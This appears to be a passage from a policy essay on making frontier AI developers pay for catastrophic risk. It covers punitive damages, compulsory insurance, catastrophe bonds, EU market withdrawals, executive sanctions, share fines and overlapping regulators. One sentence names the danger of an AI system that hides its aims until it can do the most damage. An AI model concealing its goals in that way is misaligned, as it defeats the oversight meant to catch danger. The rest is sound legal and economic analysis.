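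Weil's formula corrects for this because *N* falls when the catastrophe becomes less likely. The award for each near miss should drop to $9 billion, restoring the missing $450 million of savings. But the jury would have to recognize that the precaution had reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the developer would have to trust the jury to do so.

The opposite case, in which a developer makes near misses rarer without making catastrophes any less likely, may be worse. The developer could do this perhaps by training its models to avoid the kinds of misbehavior that lead to lawsuits. At a fixed $18 billion per near miss, this would earn it the same $450 million a year as real safety work. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might eliminate near misses this way, and therefore wants the formula to put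 heavy weight on the link between each injury and the catastrophe.

The scheme also needs plenty of near misses. The running example has 50 for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, the award for each would have to be $90 billion, and with fewer than nine it would exceed the $100 billion that the developer can pay. A developer with only $10 billion could not pay for a single near miss even at 50 per catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. One such danger is a system that hides its aims until it can do the most damage, the same danger that the drug-trial example illustrates. The 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was possibly a near miss, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

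### Juries and tiny probabilities

To win punitive damages in an American court, plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could do. The constitutional guarantee of due process also rules out most awards above nine times the compensation, and the drug-trial award is 200 times. In the hospital case, the limit was $5.4 billion on top of $600 million in compensation. If the near miss in the running example were that serious, the precaution would save the developer $135 million a year in punitive damages, $15 million in compensation for near misses and $50 million in damages after a catastrophe. The total is $200 million, exactly what the precaution costs. If the near miss were less deadly, the savings would be less than the cost. If nobody suffered a loss, there would be no plaintiff and no award.

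Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but neither can remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. Low statutory fines may tighten that limit, because courts reviewing a punitive award also compare it with the civil penalties for similar conduct. California, New York and Illinois have just set those penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

The jury would also have to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it chose 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $18 billion to $1.8 billion. If it chose 1 in 100, the award would be $180 billion, more than the developer has. Errors that large are plausible because experts disagree so widely. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance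 of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more.

Weil suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that it is able to and the chance that it would. Adding up the results gives a minimum for *N*, since there may be dangers that nobody thought to test. Weil also points out that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury, unlike a regulator, has seen how the system failed. This advantage is limited because, in fairness to the developer, Weil wants the jury to estimate the risk as it looked when the developer deployed the system, without raising the figure because something later went wrong.

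In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to improvise their estimates and the results to vary widely. If so, a developer might benefit more from spending money on lawyers than on safeguards.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

An insurer can charge a developer for risk before a near miss occurs, because premiums are due every year. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the American law on nuclear power to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the customer that ran the model, so several companies would not have to insure against the same loss. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability.

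Developers' limited assets already cap what they can pay, so a legal cap on liability is less of a favor to them than it sounds. Trout would set the legal cap well above those assets and have insurance cover the difference, but doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Compulsory insurance would also correct for developers' optimism, because premiums would reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

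The nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. The operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sending warnings that the utility had not acted on to its board and the federal regulator.

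Trout expects AI insurers to play a role similar to that of nuclear insurers. Without a history of claims, they would have to work out how a catastrophe could happen, inspect developers, advise them on prevention and pay for safety research. They might also lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but the federal government regulated the plants strictly throughout, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the plants' safety record.

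Weil rejects the nuclear model because its liability cap leaves the public to bear the worst risks. That may be tolerable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

The running example supports Weil on the cap. If liability is capped at $200 billion and an insurer prices the cover exactly, the precaution lowers the premium by $100 million a year, which is half of what the precaution costs. The cap would have to be at least $400 billion to change the developer's decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later article by Trout, puts the most that any company can buy from commercial insurers at about $20 billion. Adding that much cover to the developer's own $100 billion would raise the saving from $50 million a year to $60 million.

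In practice, insurers would charge far more than the expected loss. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At 10%, $500 million of cover costs $50 million a year, a hundred times the expected loss in the running example. Premiums this high could discourage risky releases, but they would do less to encourage a particular precaution, because an insurer this unsure of the risk probably doesn't know how much the precaution reduces it.

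### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their monitoring and advice outweigh this effect. Trout thinks this is most likely when a few policyholders face rare and very large losses under clear, strict liability. As Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI, insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes.

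Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make a developer safer, because a rival can then offer that developer a lower premium and benefit from the work. A single insurer avoids this problem. But under a negligence rule, it could keep claims down by keeping safety standards low across the whole industry, since courts tend to judge a company by what others in its industry do. Strict liability removes that option because a developer is liable for the harm it causes even if it met the industry's standards.

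Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, for named catastrophic risks and with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would let the largest companies insure themselves. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and would have the government threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if the developers did not form one.

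Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more skeptical, drawing on cyber insurance to doubt that insurers could accurately price the risk of one AI company. Trout accepts that this will be hard but replies that a crude premium, based on a company's size and how customers use its models, would still discourage developers from releasing too much too soon. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack a basic safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a mainstay of security.

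Insurers have a mixed record on rare disasters. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32% of their premiums. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property insurers had not recognized their exposure and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers cope with dangers they have thought of, even if they are unsure of the odds, but fail badly with those they have overlooked. An AI catastrophe could be a danger insurers have thought of or one they have overlooked.

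### How insurers have treated AI so far

In 2025 and 2026, many insurers tried to limit their exposure to AI. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced to cover it. To reduce this exposure, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. American regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusion forms.

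A few insurers and start-ups, by contrast, now offer policies that expressly cover AI. These pay up to $50 million, a twelfth of what the families in the hospital case would be owed. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among the start-ups in this market. Trout, who makes the most detailed case for AI insurance, works for the last of these and so has a stake in it.

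Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to provide cover for AI, as it has for other new kinds of liability. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on standards. This seems plausible for ordinary accidents, but catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

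*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined AI disaster happens. An independent safety rating would set part of the interest rate, so safer developers would pay less. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and investors demanded 10% to 14% interest, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would cover at most half a percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

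### Government as insurer of last resort

A government could charge developers for risks too large for any insurer to cover. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, and that the government cover the disasters that they and their insurers cannot. The government would probably have to help the victims anyway. In the running example, a yearly fee of $900 million without the precaution and $450 million with it would give the developer the same incentive as Weil's punitive damages, and would not depend on near misses.

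To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Trout would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee, but its competitors would then have a reason to exaggerate its risk. Trout relies on independent experts to outnumber them and on fines to prevent collusion, but acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

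The fee would also have to fall when a developer takes precautions. Under the nuclear scheme, the government's fee depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If the fee depended only on that, a developer would save nothing on it by taking precautions.

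### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that if a catastrophe did more damage than the responsible developer could pay for, all the other frontier developers would cover the excess. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a competitor that fails. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each developer's share. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards once one developer's mistakes can cost the others money. They could also act faster than a regulator.

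Suppose there are five developers like the one in the running example, each able to pay $100 billion. Victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would receive $500 billion instead of $100 billion, or somewhat less if the disaster also reduced the value of the other four companies. The developer's own incentive would not change, because it still cannot lose more than $100 billion and the precaution still saves it $50 million a year. But if the developer buys the precaution, each of its four rivals now saves $50 million a year too. Together the five companies save $250 million, more than the $200 million cost, so the rivals have good reason to press for the precaution or even help pay for it.

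Each rival would also prefer the others to pay. If one refuses to contribute, the remaining companies only break even. If two refuse, the remaining companies' savings fall to $150 million and the arrangement collapses. Monitoring has the same problem, since one rival pays for it and all of them benefit. Monitoring would also require developers to show competitors the details of unreleased models.

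If developers did cooperate on safety, they might do so at their customers' expense. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption that let developers agree to delay a dangerous model could also let them delay a safe one to keep prices up.

Sharing the bill could also make a developer more careless. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others pay anything. But Friedman also considers having the others pay sooner, because if the developer failed, its staff and technology might pass to someone less scrupulous. In the running example, if the developer had to pay only the first $20 billion, the precaution would save it $10 million a year instead of $50 million. Friedman suggests that the developer could repay its rivals over time, which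 would restore some of the incentive. The formula for each company's share is based on computing power and revenue, so a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size.

### Tort law as gap-filler or centerpiece

All three proposals depend on liability law to decide who owes what, and legal scholars disagree about how much it can do. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation to tort law, which they see mainly as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Courts take years to decide cases, and most claims settle before a judge can clarify the law. The developers most confident in their models will also worry least about lawsuits, whether or not that confidence is justified, so van der Merwe and colleagues want rules that bind everyone. They recognize that compulsory insurance might help, but note that other scholars think people overstate how closely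 insurers watch their customers.

Weil would rely mainly on tort law. Legislatures could write the liability rules in advance, so developers would not have to wait for the courts to do so. Compulsory insurance would put insurers, who are more cautious than developers, in charge of judging the risk. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for better safety practices, while regulators can require only those that already exist.

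They also disagree about strict liability. Van der Merwe and co-authors worry that it could hold back useful work, because developers capture only part of AI's benefit to society. Weil would subsidize those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would make companies insure against injuries that people's own policies already cover. The people it was meant to protect could be worse off if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety.

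Weil concedes that tort law cannot reach some harms. Nobody could sue a developer for interfering in an election, or for publishing a model that helped competitors catch up and so pushed another company into a careless release. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability rules.

A regulator that can name the right precaution, as in the running example, can require it and fine developers that skip it, without waiting for a near miss or asking a jury to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Weil's argument for making developers pay for the risk is much stronger when nobody has yet invented the right precaution, because the regulator then has nothing specific to require.

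## The case for orders, personal sanctions and fines paid in shares

A cash fine large enough to deter a company may also put its employees out of work. The law professor John Coffee argued in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) that courts therefore need penalties other than cash. Regulators can order a developer to take a dangerous model off the market, and they can punish the executives who chose to release it. Coffee's best-known proposal is to make the company pay its fine in new shares.

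### The deterrence trap

Coffee gives the example of a company with $10 million that can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of punishment. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $1 million divided by 0.08, or $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. If *A* is the most a company can pay, no fine can deter it when

*p* < *g*/*A*

The judgment-proof problem arises when the harm a company may do exceeds its assets. The deterrence trap depends on the company's gain, which is usually far smaller than the harm. It arises when the gain divided by the probability of detection exceeds the company's assets. The developer in the running example has $100 billion and saves $200 million by skipping the precaution, so the trap applies only if the detection probability is below 0.2%. Even if a launch lead raises the gain to $2.2 billion, the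 threshold is 2.2%.

If judges care who bears a fine, they will set it well below the most the company could pay, and it will deter fewer violations. Shareholders lose first, then lenders, then workers whose jobs the company cuts, and finally customers who pay higher prices. Suppose the developer can pay $5 billion before it has to lay people off. If that is the most a judge will impose, the fine deters a $2.2 billion gain only when the probability of detection is above 44%. Coffee doubted that safety violations would come to light so often. Price-fixing involves several companies, any of which may report it, but a safety violation can be known only inside one company, where the staff may sincerely believe they made a reasonable judgment.

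Judges seem reluctant to impose large fines on companies. Companies in the American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s paid an average fine of $16,550. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) cites a calculation that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. The bank Standard Chartered paid $674 million in penalties over hidden Iranian transactions that had earned it some $7 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, a penalty would have had to reach $28 billion to cancel that gain, which Coffee thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

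### Taking a model off the European market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission hurt a developer without fining it. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

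The European market is worth far more than a 3% fine. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Europe therefore accounted for at most about $1.5 billion, eleven times the maximum Article 101 fine of $138 million. If half of the foreign revenue was European, Europe accounted for about $770 million, still more than five times the fine.

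Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a developer with fewer customers spends less on running its models. Suppose the developer in the running example earns a sixth of its $50 billion turnover in Europe and keeps half of that after such costs. A complete withdrawal then costs it about $4.2 billion a year, and it loses as much as the maximum fine in a little over four months. The $1.5 billion fine alone could not deter the $2.2 billion launch, but a fine and a withdrawal together could:

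| Length of withdrawal | Lost profit | Detection probability needed, with the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 147% |
| 3 months | $1.0 billion | 87% |
| 6 months | $2.1 billion | 61% |
| 12 months | $4.2 billion | 39% |

The loss would be smaller if customers accepted an older model instead, or if the developer could run the missing test in a few weeks and return. If the developer kept 80% of its European sales by offering an older model, a year's withdrawal would cost about $830 million. But a developer may have costs that it can't reduce. Dina reports that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of computing power and largely cannot cancel it. Unless Anthropic could sell the spare capacity or use it for other customers, losing Europe would cost it close to the full amount of its European revenue.

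An order also reduces the danger directly, at least in Europe. A developer that is only fined can keep selling an untested model, but if it has to withdraw the model, European users can no longer use it to attack a hospital. The model can still run elsewhere or inside the developer's offices, and a recall can't retrieve copies if anyone could download the weights.

### Whether the Commission would use the power

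The threat of withdrawal is partly a threat of repeated fines, because Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal and the Act's penalty for ignoring the request is the same fine of up to 3%. The developer in the example could refuse, keep $4.2 billion a year of European profit and pay $1.5 billion. If it kept refusing, the Commission would presumably fine it again, and many business customers would not want to depend on a model the Commission had declared unsafe.

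Regulators also hesitate to remove products that many people rely on. Coffee describes a 1979 case in which the Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order to stop a transaction, then accepted the result after a plant closed and 1,500 people lost their jobs. Withdrawing a leading AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses at once. If developers think the Commission would order a year's withdrawal in only one of every 20 proven cases, the order adds about $210 million to the average penalty they expect in such a case, compared with $4.2 billion if it were certain.

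Narrower orders are more credible threats. The Commission could stop a developer from offering a model as an autonomous agent while leaving the chatbot available, or bar new customers until the developer had run a test. An order issued before a model's release disrupts no existing service. The AI Office can also begin a structured dialogue with a developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding. Christoph compares this to the settlements that companies offer in EU competition cases and warns that developers will notice if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances. A developer has little reason to avoid a violation if it expects to escape the penalty by negotiating afterward.

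### Court injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. In the hospital case, a judge could bar the developer from releasing another model until the developer had run the cybersecurity test in its own framework. The judge would not have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe or the value of a launch lead. California's Unfair Competition Law allows such orders, and a request for one over the 2026 Hugging Face incident is an early test of their use in AI cases.

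The penalty for disobeying an injunction depends on the court. A federal judge can impose daily fines large enough to force a company to comply. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally violates an injunction can be fined up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately, so a single breach lasting a year would cost up to about $2.2 million. Executives who disobey a court order also risk jail for contempt.

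Injunctions deter a first violation only weakly, because they mostly govern future conduct. A developer that skips the $200 million-a-year precaution for three years before a court intervenes saves $600 million, and it keeps that money even if the court orders it to start buying the precaution. The developer loses by skipping the precaution only if the order costs it more than earlier compliance would have, for instance by delaying a release or putting an outside monitor in its offices.

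### Sanctions on the people who decide

A fine on a company may cost the executive responsible for the violation very little. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion, and will gain $3 million in bonuses if a model launches on time. A $1.5 billion fine lowers the company's value by 0.3%, which costs the executive $150,000. The executive still profits from the launch even if the fine is certain. If the executive would instead forfeit $30 million of deferred pay, they would lose money on average once the probability of detection exceeds 10%.

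Coffee's 1981 article attributes most corporate crime to middle managers, whose superiors set profit targets and leave them to work out how to meet those targets. A manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a target may break the law to meet it, even with a 40% chance that the authorities will catch the company. A team leader at an AI developer could face a similar choice between admitting that a safety test failed and meeting a release date.

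Governments can make executives personally liable for fines or damages, send them to prison, or ban them from running companies. Insurers and employers can often pay an executive's fine or damages, but the executive must serve a ban or prison sentence personally. The penalties in the AI Act and the three state AI laws fall on the developer, so executives face personal punishment mainly under general law.

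Coffee's 2022 article proposes that courts limit share-based pay at a convicted company for a period of probation. Senior managers across the company would lose pay after a conviction, which would give them a reason to stop colleagues from breaking the law. A court might first have to find that the company's controls were inadequate. The article's example of share-based pay is Valeant, a drug company whose chief executive received $1 million a year in cash and no extra shares unless shareholders earned at least 15% a year over three years. If they earned 45% a year, the award was more than 1.2 million shares. Valeant bought the rights to drugs with no clear competitor and raised some prices by 600% or more.

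Prosecutors often struggle to show which executive was responsible. In getAbstract's *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee explains that large banks spread decisions across so many people that it is hard to attribute them to one person. British financial rules require banks to record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An AI law could likewise require each developer to name the executive who approves releasing a model.

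If only individuals are punished, a company can blame a junior employee and continue as before. Coffee cites Boeing, which named a former chief test pilot as the person who misled regulators about the 737 Max. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2022. Coffee would therefore punish the company as well, to give it a reason to supervise its managers and report the senior people involved.

### Whether personal liability changes conduct

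*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880, offers unusually clear evidence that it can. Creditors collecting a husband's debts had once been able to seize the property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers working at the same time could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

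Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to renew bad loans instead of admitting losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was larger where wives had brought more property, which makes it less likely that the later-married bankers took more risk only because they were younger or bolder. But these managers ran small banks and could see most of the risks they took, whereas the head of a frontier developer depends on what hundreds of researchers choose to report.

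Modern evidence from workplace safety is less encouraging. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. Executives who neglect safety duties face at least a year in prison, or a fine of up to 1 billion won, if a worker dies. The law applied at first only to businesses with 50 or more employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. The labor ministry's counts of deaths in workplace accidents allow a rough comparison:

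| Employers and projects | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough for the law to apply from 2022 | 248 | 256 | 244 | −2% |
| Smaller | 435 | 388 | 354 | −19% |

Deaths fell much faster at smaller employers than at larger ones, but the reverse should have happened if the threat of prison had worked quickly. The figures show no sign of a large early effect, though they don't prove that the law failed. The counts are not adjusted for the number of people at work, construction slowed in 2023, and a few disasters can change a year's total. Courts also convicted nobody under the law until April 2023, so executives may have doubted that they would be punished.

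Personal sanctions may also shift misconduct to areas that nobody monitors. In a 2015 article in *The Accounting Review*, Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu studied companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks, which let a company recover executives' pay if its accounts prove wrong. They found that managers manipulated the accounting less but instead changed real business decisions to improve reported profits, which clawbacks did not punish. An AI executive could similarly ask staff not to write down worrying test results. Safety staff are especially exposed to personal sanctions because they are the most likely to know about a flaw, so good candidates might refuse the job.

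Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing executives who ignore or hide a warning and protecting those who report one. Coffee doubts that limits on pay would drive executives away, because much of their skill is specific to one company. AI researchers' skills seem less tied to one company, since they often move between rival developers.

### How a share fine works

Coffee's equity fine requires a convicted company to issue new shares and give them to a fund for crime victims. The company loses no cash, so it can still pay its staff and suppliers. Existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. If there are *N* shares and the fund is to own a fraction *s* of the company afterward, the company must issue

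*N* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

new shares. Coffee bases the calculation on the share price before news of the offense, so that the fall in price caused by the news does not distort the fine.

This matters most for a company whose investors expect profits that it hasn't yet earned. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026). Those two figures imply about 18.5 billion shares. Coffee once suggested fines of 1%, 5% and 20% of a company's shares for a first, second and third conviction. Treating each as a separate fine at that closing price gives:

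| Fund's stake | Value | New shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 billion | 187 million |
| 5% | $90 billion | 975 million |
| 20% | $360 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 5% fine would lower the value of each share by about $5. It is roughly 650 times the largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic based on its 2025 revenue. Paid in cash, the $90 billion fine would exceed the $81 billion raised in the share offering (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for computing power.

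Large share fines could deter violations that the authorities rarely prove. If the developer in the running example is worth $500 billion, a 10% share fine costs its owners $50 billion. That deters the $2.2 billion launch if the probability of detection is above 4.4%. If the authorities prove one omission in 100, the expected fine is $500 million, which equals the expected harm from a year without the precaution.

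Coffee's later version might not allow such a fine, because it suggests that legislators could cap the amount at twice the company's gain or the victims' loss. If a violation has harmed nobody yet, the cap would be twice the gain, as with American cartel fines. That cap is too low to deter violations that the authorities prove less than half the time. To deter hidden violations, the law would need a higher cap or one based on the risk to the public.

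### Dilution and control

Shareholders would complain that they had done nothing wrong, but Coffee argues in a 2021 essay that "deterrence requires that someone feel the penalty". Large investment funds now own much of the stock in public companies and have the votes to replace managers. But they have little reason to watch any one company closely when they hold thousands, and a 5% loss on one hardly affects their clients.

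Employees at AI developers often receive much of their pay in shares, so they would bear part of the fine. Someone with $2 million of Anthropic stock would lose $100,000 from the 5% fine, even if they were a safety researcher who had objected to the release. That loss is still better than losing a job. The prospect of it could encourage staff to raise concerns before a violation, but it could also discourage them from disclosing one that has already happened.

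Coffee expected share fines to frighten managers by giving a fund a large block of stock that it might sell to a hostile bidder. This would not work at Anthropic, because buying the fund's 5% would not give a bidder control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company of its co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. The same arrangement would also prevent a fine from handing control of a safety-minded company to owners who care only about profit. At a company with ordinary voting rights, a court could avoid that outcome by requiring non-voting shares.

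If the fund kept the shares, public compensation for victims would also depend partly on the developer's profits, and the government might hesitate to restrict the developer's models. Coffee would have an independent trustee sell the shares and spread the money across other investments. A $90 billion sale would be larger than Anthropic's initial public offering, the biggest on record, and would probably depress the share price unless the trustee took years to complete it.

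A company that investors value so highly can also raise cash by selling shares. If Anthropic sold $90 billion of new stock to pay a fine, its shareholders would be in much the same position as under Coffee's plan. The share fine is more useful when investors won't buy new stock, which is likely after a serious violation. For a developer that can still raise money, a higher ceiling on cash fines would achieve most of the same effect with less new law. After a catastrophe that destroyed the company's value, neither method would raise much, because its shares would be worth very little.

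No American legislature has adopted the equity fine, although Coffee reports that Scotland and Australia studied it and drafted legislation. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Commission no power to make a company issue shares.

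## Whether several regimes should punish the same failure

From January 2027, a developer that skips one safety test could have to answer to the European Commission, a data protection authority, three state Attorneys General and the victims' lawyers. Critics say uncoordinated penalties add up to more than anyone intended, waste investigators' time and make companies afraid to admit mistakes. Defenders of overlap reply that other enforcers can act when one is short of staff, slow or under political pressure.

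### The case against overlap

In *Overenforcement*, Bierschbach and Stein (2005) define overenforcement as a total sanction larger than optimal deterrence requires. The total includes losses that no court imposes, such as lost customers. Fines that are each reasonable can together exceed the optimal level. Suppose a developer publishes an incomplete safety document, which does the public $500,000 of harm, and the authorities catch half of such breaches. The right fine is $1 million, because the expected penalty then equals the harm. If four authorities each impose that fine, the expected penalty is $2 million, and the developer will spend up to $2 million to prevent $500,000 of harm.

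The obvious remedy is to lower the fines, but Bierschbach and Stein argue that this is sometimes impossible, partly because a low penalty can suggest that the offense doesn't matter. In those cases, they would change the rules of evidence or procedure to make liability less likely. In the example, requiring stronger proof would restore the right incentive if it cut the chance of each fine from one in two to one in eight.

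Enforcers may also have their own reasons to punish a failure that others are already punishing. Lemos and Minzner argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014) that American public enforcers often seek large awards out of self-interest, because an agency may keep part of the money or build its reputation on the total. State Attorneys General can bring similar claims under fifty states' laws, and the law professor Dishman describes how they combine in multistate actions and piggyback on one another's cases. An Attorney General who joins late can share in the recovery without paying for most of the investigation.

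Industry groups complain more about duplicated work. DOT Europe's *Streamlining the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), written for a trade association of digital companies, objects that one incident can require several reports to different regulators, each with its own form and tight deadline. The Business Roundtable's *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction* similarly objects to repetitive inspections and data collection in the United States. In the hospital case, the developer would normally have 72 hours to tell a data protection authority about the stolen records, and would also have to report the incident to California. Its engineers would be writing these reports while trying to stop the model. When two authorities investigate the same release, they also use staff who could have examined another developer.

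Overlapping regimes can also discourage developers from reporting their own violations. Suppose a developer discovers that its staff skipped a test and considers telling California's Attorney General, who might waive the $1 million fine. The European Commission could then use the confession to impose a fine of up to $1.5 billion. If the developer puts the chance of discovery at 10%, its expected fine for staying silent is about $150 million, while confessing could lead to a fine ten times as large. The US Department of Justice now offers not to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), but that offer doesn't bind the European Commission.

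### The case for a second enforcer

De Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, defend overlap in EU digital law, including the AI Act. Data protection authorities can't handle every case with their budgets from member states, so they pursue a few as examples and enforce the law inadequately in many others. Other authorities can take up some of those cases. They also bring different skills, such as a cybersecurity authority's experience with data leaks. More speculatively, de Hert and Hajduk suggest that an active authority may shame a passive one into acting.

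They warn that authorities with overlapping powers may reach conflicting decisions, and that it is difficult to tell useful redundancy from excess. They also note that the Commission is a political institution as well as a regulator, which creates a risk of political capture. This risk is especially relevant to frontier models because only the Commission can fine their developers under Article 101.

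American scholars have made similar arguments about cases that both public agencies and private citizens can bring. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* borrows the engineering idea of a backup system that takes over when the main one fails. It finds that redundant enforcers can compensate for errors, scarce resources, missing information and officials who pursue their own interests, if the enforcers differ enough from one another. For instance, victims of an AI agent know what it did to them, while a regulator can demand the developer's test records before anybody is hurt.

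The legal scholar Bartholomew defends overlapping antitrust enforcement, which The Regulatory Review's *Harmonizing Antitrust Enforcement* (2024) calls a "belt and suspenders approach". Bartholomew argues that this isn't overenforcement because enforcers can't duplicate one another's relief. That is partly true for AI. The European Commission can take a model off the European market and an American jury can compensate an American family, but neither can provide the other's remedy. Fines from the EU, California and New York for the same release are much closer to duplicates.

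Uncertainty about which rule will work is another reason for overlap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (2018) compares overlapping rules to a diversified portfolio, because having several reduces the damage if one fails. The comparison fits frontier AI well. California relies mainly on safety frameworks that developers publish, the EU on evaluations and Illinois partly on outside audits, and nobody has enough experience to say which of these will catch a dangerous model.

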